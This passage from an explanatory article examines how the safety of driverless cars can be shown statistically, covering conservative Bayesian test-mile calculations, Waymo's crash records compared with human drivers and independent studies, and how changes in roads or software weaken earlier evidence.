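Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor with the least confidence after the test. An assessor whose full prior fits the two statements can then be sure of at least that much confidence, without specifying the rest of the prior.

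If the test has no deaths, the worst prior puts all the probability at two rates. It puts 90 percent at ε, the highest rate the first belief allows, because a clean record would count more in favor of any safer car. It puts the other 10 percent just above the human rate p, where a bad car is hardest to detect, because a car with a much higher rate would probably have killed someone during the test.

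The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and 95 percent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Each death-free mile multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), so after n miles they are about 9 × e^((p − ε)n). Setting this equal to 19 gives

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε)

which is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million.

Fewer miles are needed entirely because the assessor starts out 90 percent confident, so the miles only have to raise that confidence to 95 percent. With a starting confidence of 50 percent, the same formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure. With 10 percent, it gives 476 million. An assessor who was already 95 percent confident would need no test miles.

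An assessor would have to justify 90 percent confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest building a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, without machine learning, so that engineers could verify it by conventional methods. They add that the assessor could look at how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to have faults. This is reasonable for a car built that way, but Waymo's onboard layer for checking trajectories also uses AI techniques, so the same reasoning does not apply directly. The inventors of the method accept that nobody has yet worked out how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

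The method can never support a claim that the rate is below ε, however long the fleet drives without a death, because the stated beliefs give no reason to favor any lower rate. The worst prior also depends on which quantity is being assessed. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who takes the worst prior for one quantity, such as confidence in a bound, and reuses it for another, such as the expected death rate, can be too optimistic while believing the result is cautious.

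### What one death does

Conservative Bayesian inference loses its advantage over RAND's method after a single death. To show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, RAND's classical method requires 275 million miles with no deaths, or 435 million with one. Conservative Bayesian inference, with the same 90 percent prior belief as before, requires 69 million miles with no deaths, but about 1.6 billion with one.

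The reason is that the worst prior changes after a death. The assessor initially believed that the car was *at least* 100 times safer than human drivers, which includes the possibility that it is millions of times safer. After a death, the most skeptical choice is to put the 90 percent probability at the bottom of the allowed range, at one death per quadrillion miles. If good cars are that safe, a death is nearly impossible for them, so the death almost certainly came from a bad car. The death cuts the odds that the car is good by a factor of about 11 million, and the fleet then needs a very long death-free stretch to restore them.

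Zhao and colleagues work through a larger case with 43 deaths, where the claim is that the death rate is no higher than 0.872 per 100 million miles. Their conservative method requires 78.9 billion miles, about 12 times the 6.4 billion they give for a Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. They also compare their result with RAND's 5 billion miles, but that comparison is less fair because those miles would show only that the car beats the human rate of 1.09, which is an easier claim.

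They defend the difference as serving public safety, since the method excludes hidden optimism. It does, but the result also depends heavily on the floor of one death per quadrillion miles, which nobody can measure. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so a quadrillion miles is about 300 years of all the driving in the country. If the assessor set the floor at one death per trillion miles instead, the requirement after one death would fall from 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million. Few people who expect a car to be very safe would expect it to be as safe as the floor. The 1.6 billion miles is best read as the distance that would satisfy every assessor who shares the two beliefs, including the most skeptical. An assessor with evidence for a higher floor, or for where in the range good cars tend to fall, could justify a smaller figure.

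### Does every mile count the same?

All these calculations assume that miles are independent and that the risk in each is the same. Neither is strictly true of driving.

Even if some miles are riskier than others, the formula gives a valid bound on the *average* risk of the miles driven, because the chance of a death-free record depends on the total risk across all of them. But that bound may not hold for other miles, or for a subset of these. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, 5 percent of them in hard conditions. With under 14 million hard miles, the 3/p formula rules out only death rates above 22 per 100 million miles in those conditions, about 20 times the national average.

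Changing the software during a long test breaks the assumption more directly. Kalra and Paddock note that such changes may require still more test miles, even if each one is an improvement. Deciding how far miles driven with the old version can count as evidence for the new one is a separate problem.

Test miles are not independent when a single cause can affect the results of many of them. A fault in one software release can affect every car in the fleet on the same day, and one crash can kill several people. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how this lack of independence affects a conservative assessment of a safety monitor, a component that repeatedly decides whether to allow the car's planned movement or to intervene. In the paper's model, the chance of a correct decision can depend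 on whether the previous decision was correct, and the assessor can have some doubt about independence.

As the monitor makes more correct decisions in a row, the assessor's confidence rises at first but eventually falls, approaching zero after enough correct decisions. This happens because easy conditions tend to persist, so a long perfect run could come from an excellent monitor or from a mediocre one that has been through a long easy stretch. As the run grows, a sufficiently skeptical assessor finds the second explanation more likely. The less the assessor initially doubts independence, the longer the ordinary calculation remains a good guide. Miles spread across many days, places and kinds of weather are therefore better evidence than the same number of miles on one quiet route.

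### Does the record show what happened?

The calculations also assume that the records of failures are complete and accurate. This assumption is mostly sound for deaths, which police and the press seldom miss, but less so for injuries. If a company's records miss one injury crash in five, it needs 25 percent more miles without a recorded injury to support the same claim. Human crashes also go unrecorded, and correcting for that reduces the miles needed. Kalra and Paddock estimate that including unreported injuries raises the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles, which lowers the failure-free requirement from 3.9 million miles to 2.9 million.

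The number of test miles needed also depends on which crashes count as failures. If a speeding driver hits a robotaxi from behind and dies, a fair comparison has to include that death, even if the company feels its car did nothing wrong, because the human benchmark includes every death regardless of fault. Leaving it out would be a serious error in a small record, because one death can add more than a billion miles to the conservative requirement.

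A less obvious problem is that some logs record every failure but not its type. The monitor that Salako and Muhammad study can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous movement. An assessor who can't tell which occurred might treat all failures alike and then apply the conservative method, expecting this to err on the side of safety.

Ignoring the type of failure is correct when the record contains no failures, because the missing detail makes no difference. After one failure, it can be badly wrong. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure and then fails once. If the assessor ignores the type of failure, restoring the earlier confidence takes about 10 billion further correct decisions, compared with about 10 trillion if the assessor takes the type into account. At ten decisions a second and 25 mph, that is roughly 7 million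 miles compared with 7 billion.

Knowing the type of failure makes the assessor more cautious here because it allows a more damaging explanation. If the monitor missed a danger, a skeptic can suppose that good monitors almost never do so and that nearly all their failures are needless interventions, in which case this monitor is probably not a good one. If the assessor's prior beliefs are weaker and allow that a good monitor might *never* fail in one of the two ways, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of correct decisions restores it. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

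The paper's analysis covers missing labels but not wrong ones, which may be the harder problem. When a monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, engineers cannot tell from the log whether braking was necessary, so they have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in simulation. The paper's example log has 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the engineers had wrongly marked one in 10,000 of the other decisions as correct, there would be about five more failures, and the true failure rate would be more than double the recorded one. Measuring a failure rate that low requires labels that are more reliable than the monitor.

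## What do the crash records of driverless cars show?

Injury crashes are common enough to measure over the distance Waymo's driverless cars have covered. In 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, the cars had about 183 crashes that hurt someone. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison covers only surface streets.

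| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |

Waymo publishes its overall results as rates and reductions, so the larger counts are approximate.

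### Which crashes count

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that every operator must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. It counts a crash as an injury crash if a report alleges that anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was parked in a valid space, because police data would not list the car as a crashed vehicle in either case. For example, if a Waymo robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it hit only each other, Waymo does not count the crash.

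The comparison uses the number of crashed vehicles on both sides, for the reason given earlier. The number of injured people isn't available from the federal reports, which give only the worst injury in each crash.

The benchmark for human drivers comes from police records. Because 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, Waymo divides the police count by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo applies no correction to airbag crashes, and its reduction in those is also 82 percent.

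The 95 percent reduction reported in headlines such as Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) is based on only three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could plausibly be from 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the case "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90 percent.

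### The crashes that remain

The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sorted the crashes from Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types. Compared with the human benchmarks, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent. Waymo's figures through June 2026 show the same pattern over nearly five times as many miles.

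| Type of injury crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, sideways contact | 12 | 68 | −82% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. In many of them, another driver probably ran into the robotaxi. The airbag data fit this explanation, because in about five of every six crashes that set off airbags, they went off only in a vehicle other than Waymo's. Better driving by the robotaxi can prevent only some front-to-rear collisions, so they may be slow to decline.

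*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looks for similar patterns across all companies that file federal reports. It compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort written descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the categories used in a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which minor crashes Jang left out. The share that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large.

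In the more severe rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers as a whole, the two numbers are equal, since each such collision has one driver in each role. Excluding Waymo's crashes, the figure was 14 per 100, with a plausible range of 0 to 45. Nearly all the non-Waymo crashes involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in 2023, so we can learn little from them about the companies now competing with Waymo.

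A crash type's share of all crashes can also fall because other types have become more common. If robotaxis were hit from behind far more often than other cars, every other type would look rarer. Waymo's crash rates per mile rule this out for its own fleet, but nobody can check it for companies that don't publish their mileage.

### An outside count

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching a car.

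The three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 crashes to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Waymo's cars with no human driver, which had driven about 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of these. The table compares the rate of these 64 crashes per million miles with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

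| Area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All areas | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60 to 75 percent. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81 percent. The overall human rate gives most weight to the cities where people drive most, but weighting it by Waymo's miles instead barely changes the overall reduction, to 67 percent. The Austin result is uninformative because Waymo drove only 0.555 million miles there and had two crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance.

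Judging crashes from short written descriptions is subjective, and the errors could favor either Waymo or human drivers. People fail to report many crashes that a reasonable person would report, which makes the human crash rate look too low and Waymo look worse by comparison. But the federal data record police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. If they had counted every crash with police involvement, they would have had about 180 crashes rather than 159. The same percentage increase in Waymo's crashes would reduce the 68 percent to about 64 percent.

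The study also offers evidence on whether robotaxis cause rear-end collisions by braking unpredictably. If they often did, other drivers should rear-end them more often than they rear-end human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, with an interval from 65 percent less to 3 percent more. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often, though that figure is based on two crashes.

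### Why San Francisco looks so different

San Francisco has the smallest statistically significant improvement in the IIHS study, at 35 percent, but the largest improvement in Waymo's injury data, at 90 percent. Most of the gap comes from the different human injury rates used as benchmarks. The next table compares these rates per million miles.

| Area | IIHS human rate | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the 32% correction |
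|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the two sources agree to within 4 percent in Phoenix and Los Angeles but still differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for where in the city its cars drive.

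The comparison with human drivers also depends on which crashes are counted. In the IIHS data, 53 percent of police-reported human crashes around San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, most likely because police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes. Arizona's lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage compared with California's $1,000, probably contributes. The researchers judged Waymo's crashes by the same standard in both places, so the San Francisco comparison includes many minor Waymo crashes but leaves out similar human ones. When only injury crashes are counted, Waymo's rate in the IIHS data was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in San Francisco, close to the 82 percent difference in Phoenix and 78 percent in Los Angeles.

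Waymo's benchmark is the better match for San Francisco because it covers the streets where the cars drove. The earlier work on location adjustment gives a location-matched human rate of 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles. The IIHS rate for Waymo is 81 percent lower than that, instead of 35 percent lower. The size of Waymo's advantage in a single city can therefore depend more on which human data is used than on how its cars drove.

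### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records or written crash descriptions. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo staff, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. An early study of 3.8 million miles found 76 percent fewer property-damage claims against Waymo and no injury claims.

The larger study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that it found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Part of this reduction could have come from the cars being new, since recent models have better brakes, sensors and driver assistance. Swiss Re therefore also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018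 to 2021, and still found 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

These claims are for damage for which someone holds the driver or the company liable. If another car hits a robotaxi waiting at a light, there would usually be no such claim against the robotaxi's company. The claims therefore come closer to measuring the crashes a driver causes, whereas Waymo and IIHS count every crash Waymo's cars are in. The reductions are large on both measures, so they are less likely to result from the method of counting.

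### Where the numbers are too small

Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had no such crashes in any of them. The evidence for this figure is much stronger in some of these cities than in others. If x crashes would be expected at the human rate, the chance that drivers with that rate would have none is e^(−x).

| Area | Miles (millions) | Human rate per million | Expected crashes | Chance of none at the human rate |
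|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 15% |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence of a lower rate of serious crashes, and the Austin result is fairly good evidence. The Atlanta result would be unsurprising even if the cars were no better than people at avoiding serious crashes. Less severe crashes are more informative there, since Waymo had about 7 injury crashes in Atlanta, while human drivers would have had about 56.

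Deaths have so far been too rare to compare separately. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles on these cities' surface streets. At that rate, they would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none, so the absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles is only weak evidence that it is safer. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about six, and Waymo would need to have at most one for the difference to be statistically significant.

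Pooling crash data from different software versions hides changes over time. Waymo's earlier count was 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By June 2026 the total was about 80 in 271.3 million, so the rate over the 200 million miles in between was about 0.23 per million. The human benchmark hardly changed, so easier streets probably don't explain the drop. Better software is a more likely explanation, and the pooled rate probably makes Waymo's recent cars look worse than they are.

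Pooling could just as easily hide a bad release. If a version had twice the usual injury rate and drove 5 million miles before engineers replaced it, it would add only three or four crashes to the 183. As the fleet grows, Waymo could compare shorter periods. The fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and it drove more than a third of its mid-2026 total in the following six months.

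### Empty cars

A robotaxi driving to a pickup has no one aboard who could be injured, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car. Of those 31, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes with someone aboard. Empty cars put fewer people at risk, which is a real benefit, but this doesn't show that they drive better.

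Jang estimated how much empty cars affect the comparison across all companies. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. When only occupied driverless cars are counted, the figure is 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference. As a rough check, raising Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion would take it from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 percent below the human benchmark.

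Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone. So the empty seats cannot explain most of the drop in injury crashes, though they do exaggerate it somewhat.

### Which human drivers?

Waymo's benchmark includes all drivers on the road, but critics argue that a machine should have to beat a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues call both comparisons legitimate. The first compares robotaxis with the way people actually drive, and the second with how well a person could drive. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in its collision-avoidance tests, but it has no crash rate for such drivers. To match Waymo's injury rate, they would have to crash 82 percent less often than the average driver on the same streets.

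Driverless cars can also be compared with professional drivers. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco, who do the same job in the same city. They found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, which is a reason not to treat one company's record as evidence about another's. But Waymo had only about a million driverless miles in that comparison, too few to learn much about injuries. Waymo says that a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers would be enlightening, but that no public data cover those drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

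### Who produces the evidence

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies of Waymo's safety and co-wrote the Swiss Re work. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that a good comparison needs the company's help, because the company has the mileage and the details of each crash, but that it also has an interest in the result. They ask for open methods and independent replication, but don't conclude that company studies are invalid.

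Waymo answers that its main studies passed peer review and that its data are public. It also publishes human benchmarks before it has driven enough miles for a comparison, as it has done for fatal crashes, which makes it harder to pick a flattering benchmark afterwards. When the IIHS study came out, Waymo said the study validated the company's own analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

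The IIHS researchers judged crashes and chose a benchmark independently, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. Waymo's true mileage would have to be less than a fifth of what it reports for its injury rate to equal the human benchmark. Missing crashes are a more realistic concern than an error that large. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise in 2024 after that company failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Hiding hundreds of injury crashes would be harder, since the people hurt could go to the police, a lawyer or the press.

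Researchers from Waymo, IIHS, Swiss Re and several universities have also drawn up a checklist for such studies, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). It recommends comparing driverless cars with a benchmark whose crashes and miles match theirs in severity, geography, road type and operating conditions. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system averages a million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another averages 500,000 against 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than their benchmarks, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50 percent fewer.

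The checklist makes weak comparisons easier to spot and is on its way to becoming an international standard. Two of the three IIHS authors helped write it alongside Waymo staff. This collaboration doesn't undermine the IIHS count, which is much less favorable to Waymo in San Francisco than the company's own. But researchers with no such ties have done less research of this kind.

### What is known about other companies

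No other robotaxi company's public record supports a comparison like Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. From July 2021 to December 2024, the IIHS researchers counted 53 crashes involving Zoox cars, supervised and driverless together, and judged 10 of them possibly police-reportable. Ten such crashes would be a good record over 20 million miles but a poor one over one million, so the count can't show how safe the cars are without their mileage.

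Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period IIHS studied. The crash rates Tesla publishes for its driver-assistance system come from supervised driving. The federal order covers only American roads, not the Chinese cities where Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate robotaxis.

Crash counts are hard to compare between companies because companies report driverless crashes differently. Waymo lists the operator as "none", while Cruise listed a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" in the 2021–2024 data returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is a misleading sign of severity because companies tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, however light the damage. Only the robotaxi needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed one in 159.

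The written descriptions can also mislead, because the companies write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Jang's language model, which used the descriptions, classified only 7 of those crashes that way. Automating the slow work that the IIHS researchers did by hand could therefore bias the results toward the companies' point of view.

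Changes in the reporting rules can also distort trends. Since June 2025, the order has exempted many minor crashes that companies previously had to report, so a drop in the number of reports may have nothing to do with safety. Lin and colleagues argue that such records are suited to spotting defects, which is why NHTSA collected them, but that ranking companies requires data designed for comparison.

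IIHS president David Harkey similarly said the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Eric Teoh, the study's lead author, called the results encouraging but said the task now is to "get the data collection system right" so that safety can be tracked as the cars spread. Teoh's paper calls reading every description by hand unsustainable. It recommends one main record per crash, the injury scale police already use, and monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. With those data, researchers could calculate a crash rate for Zoox or Tesla as readily as for Waymo.

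## What happens to the evidence when the roads or the software change?

A crash rate describes the cars, streets and software that produced it, and all three keep changing. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is based partly on miles driven several years ago. In the formula R = Σ w(s) × r(s), a change can alter how often the car meets each scenario, w(s), the chance of a crash when it does, r(s), or both. The older miles give only the total R from before the change, not the separate values of w(s) and r(s).

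Operating-domain drift is a change in operating conditions, or in the area served, that makes earlier evidence less relevant. It can happen because the surroundings change, a company starts serving a new place, or other road users adapt to driverless cars. New software or sensors can make the evidence from earlier miles just as doubtful, even if the roads stay the same.

### Changes in the surroundings

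Seasonal changes are the easiest to allow for because they happen every year. Once a company's cars have driven enough in the rain to measure their crash rate in those conditions, the company can use weather records to forecast how much a wet winter will raise their overall crash rate.

A fleet's driving record can't predict its safety in conditions the cars have rarely encountered. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026), the software might slow a car and then drive it into standing water on faster roads. As an interim measure, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Even a thousand dry-weather trips over the same stretch would provide almost no evidence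 of how the cars would behave there in a flood.

Roadworks put cones, workers and temporary lane markings on streets that a fleet has driven many times. A new traffic rule changes what counts as correct driving. If a city bans right turns on red, the thousands of smooth right turns on red in a company's logs become evidence that its cars will break the law unless engineers change them.

### New areas and new types of road

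When a fleet enters a new city, the frequency of nearly every scenario changes, and the cars encounter some scenarios for the first time. Waymo operated in at least 13 areas by November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), but its published comparison with human drivers covers five. For the others, the public evidence is mostly about how the cars performed elsewhere.

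A human benchmark matched to the new streets isn't enough to predict a robotaxi's crash rate there, because that rate may not change in step with people's. It might rise only slightly in a city that is more dangerous because more people drive drunk, but it might rise as much as the human rate in a city where steep hills hide cross traffic.

Moving to a new type of road can change driving conditions more than moving to a new city. Downtown Phoenix and downtown Austin both have traffic lights, crosswalks and parked cars. Freeways a few hundred yards from either have none of these, and their traffic moves more than twice as fast.

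### Road users who adapt

People may also change their behavior around driverless cars as they get used to them. Suppose pedestrians step out in front of a robotaxi once every 1,000 miles, and the car fails to stop in time once in every 10,000 of those cases. That produces 0.1 collisions per million miles. If pedestrians learn that the cars nearly always brake, and step out three times as often, the rate triples to 0.3 with the same software on the same streets. The rate could rise further if they also leave the car less room to stop.

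A good safety record could itself cause this kind of drift, since people take more risks with a car they trust. Adaptation can also improve safety, for example if drivers who expect a robotaxi to keep to the speed limit follow it at a greater distance. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, but they used crashes up to the end of 2024, when the fleet was much smaller. The result may not hold in a city where robotaxis are much more common.

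Weather records and road maps don't show changes in people's behavior, so a company has to look for them in its own logs. One sign would be a steady increase in how often its cars brake hard for pedestrians on the same streets at the same hours.

### New software and sensors

A software update changes r(s), the chance of a crash in each scenario, but not the roads. If the software is built from separate modules, engineers can argue that changing one leaves the others unchanged. That argument is weaker for a system that learns most of the mapping from sensor readings to trajectory, because retraining it to handle one situation can change how it behaves in others.

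An update can also make a car safer on average but more dangerous in some situations. Suppose common situations cause 0.60 injury crashes per million miles and rare ones cause 0.07, for a total of 0.67. A new version halves the rate for common situations to 0.30 and triples the rate for rare ones to 0.21. The total falls to 0.51, and the car is safer for most of the people it encounters. But the old record now understates the crash rate in rare situations by a factor of three, and detecting the change would take a great many miles of driving.

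New sensors raise a similar difficulty, because their readings differ from those the models learned from. Waymo runs two generations of its driving system, the fifth and the sixth, and miles driven by one are weaker evidence of the other's safety than of its own.

### Why not start again from zero?

If evaluators took the seemingly cautious step of discarding the old miles after every change, no software version, however good, would ever build up a record long enough to settle whether it causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At that pace, a version that stayed in service for four weeks would drive about 15 million miles and have around ten injury crashes at the usual rate. Average human drivers would have nearly 60, so this record would be enough to show that the version is safer than they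 are at avoiding injuries. It would show almost nothing about deaths, because human drivers would have only about a one-in-three chance of a fatal crash over that distance.

Discarding the evidence of safety after every update would also give companies a reason to delay repairs. A company that found a dangerous fault might not fix it until it had finished a long test.

Miles driven by an old version are still evidence about a new one, because the new version usually drives the same cars on the same streets, and engineers train it on much of the same data. Waymo's rate of airbag crashes fell by about half as the company replaced one version with another, which is some reason to expect that the next version will be no worse. That drop is weaker evidence about any particular skill, as Waymo's failed attempt to fix how its cars handle school buses showed. Evaluators should give the old miles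 some weight, but they need to justify how much.

### Carrying a clean record into new conditions

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference from one set of operating conditions to two, as a way to reuse evidence after conditions change. In its example, a car drives in the same city in autumn and winter (A) and then in spring and summer (B). The car and the road network stay the same, but the frequency of rain, darkness, glare and heavy traffic changes.

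Let X_A and X_B be the chances that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from A or from B. The assessor states three beliefs:

1. With 80 percent confidence, X_A is at most 1 in 10,000.
2. With 80 percent confidence, X_B is at most 1 in 10,000.
3. With 90 percent confidence, B is no worse than A, meaning that X_B is no greater than X_A.

The car then gets through n_A scenarios in A and n_B scenarios in B without a failure. For any given pair of failure chances x_A and x_B, the probability of this clean record is

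(1 − x_A)^(n_A) × (1 − x_B)^(n_B)

Many combined priors for X_A and X_B fit the three beliefs. The method updates each one with the clean record and reports the lowest resulting confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make. Here the claim is that X_B is at most 1 in 1,000.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues put this confidence at 84.4 percent after 200 failure-free scenarios in B and none in A. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from A raises it to about 89.9 percent. They estimate that these 1,000 scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 in B, or roughly eight old scenarios for each new one.

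More evidence from A soon stops helping, and the reason lies in the third belief. The assessor starts with a 20 percent doubt about B. Being 90 percent confident that B is no worse than A leaves a 10 percent chance that it is worse, and a skeptic can place half of the doubt about B there. In that half, the car is excellent in winter and bad in summer, so a clean winter record does nothing to rule it out. In the other half, the car is bad in summer and at least as bad in winter, and enough clean winter scenarios make this very unlikely. Before any driving in B, the guaranteed confidence therefore cannot rise above

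0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89 percent

even after a billion clean scenarios in A. After 200 clean scenarios in B the ceiling is about 90.5 percent, and by the paper's figures the first 1,000 scenarios from A already come within a point of it.

A better argument that B is no worse would raise confidence more than a longer record in A. If the assessor could justify 95 percent confidence in the third belief instead of 90, the ceiling before any driving in B would rise from 89 to 94 percent. The paper's support for the 90 percent is that adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14 percent of driving in A and 9 percent in B. Those two numbers are relevant, but getting from them to 90 percent is a matter of judgment. Counting adverse scenarios also assumes that engineers know which ones are adverse for the car. Summer brings less rain, but it may bring more children playing in the street,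 and a car that handles rain well but children badly would be less safe in B.

The example's exact figures should be read as illustrations. An assessor could hold all three beliefs by putting 80 percent probability on a failure chance in B of 1 in 10,000 and 20 percent on one just above 1 in 1,000. After 200 clean scenarios in B and none in A, the confidence would be

0.8 × 0.9999^200 / (0.8 × 0.9999^200 + 0.2 × 0.999^200) ≈ 82.7 percent

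which is lower than the 84.4 percent the paper gives as its worst case. The target of one failure in 1,000 scenarios is also far too lax for a robotaxi service. The explanation of why old evidence runs out does not depend on either of these details.

The method's main limitation is that it assumes the software stays the same. The paper leaves software updates to future work, and combining an update with a change of conditions is harder than handling either alone. In principle, an assessor could treat the old version as A and the new one as B, but would then have to justify a stated level of confidence that the update did not make the car less safe overall. The method also helps little when the new conditions are plainly harder, as with a move from Phoenix to a city with snow, because nobody could honestly claim much confidence that the car would be as safe there.

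### How an insurer weighs old evidence

Insurers had to deal with thin and partly relevant records long before self-driving cars. They use a credibility factor, Z, which runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much weight a group's own record receives:

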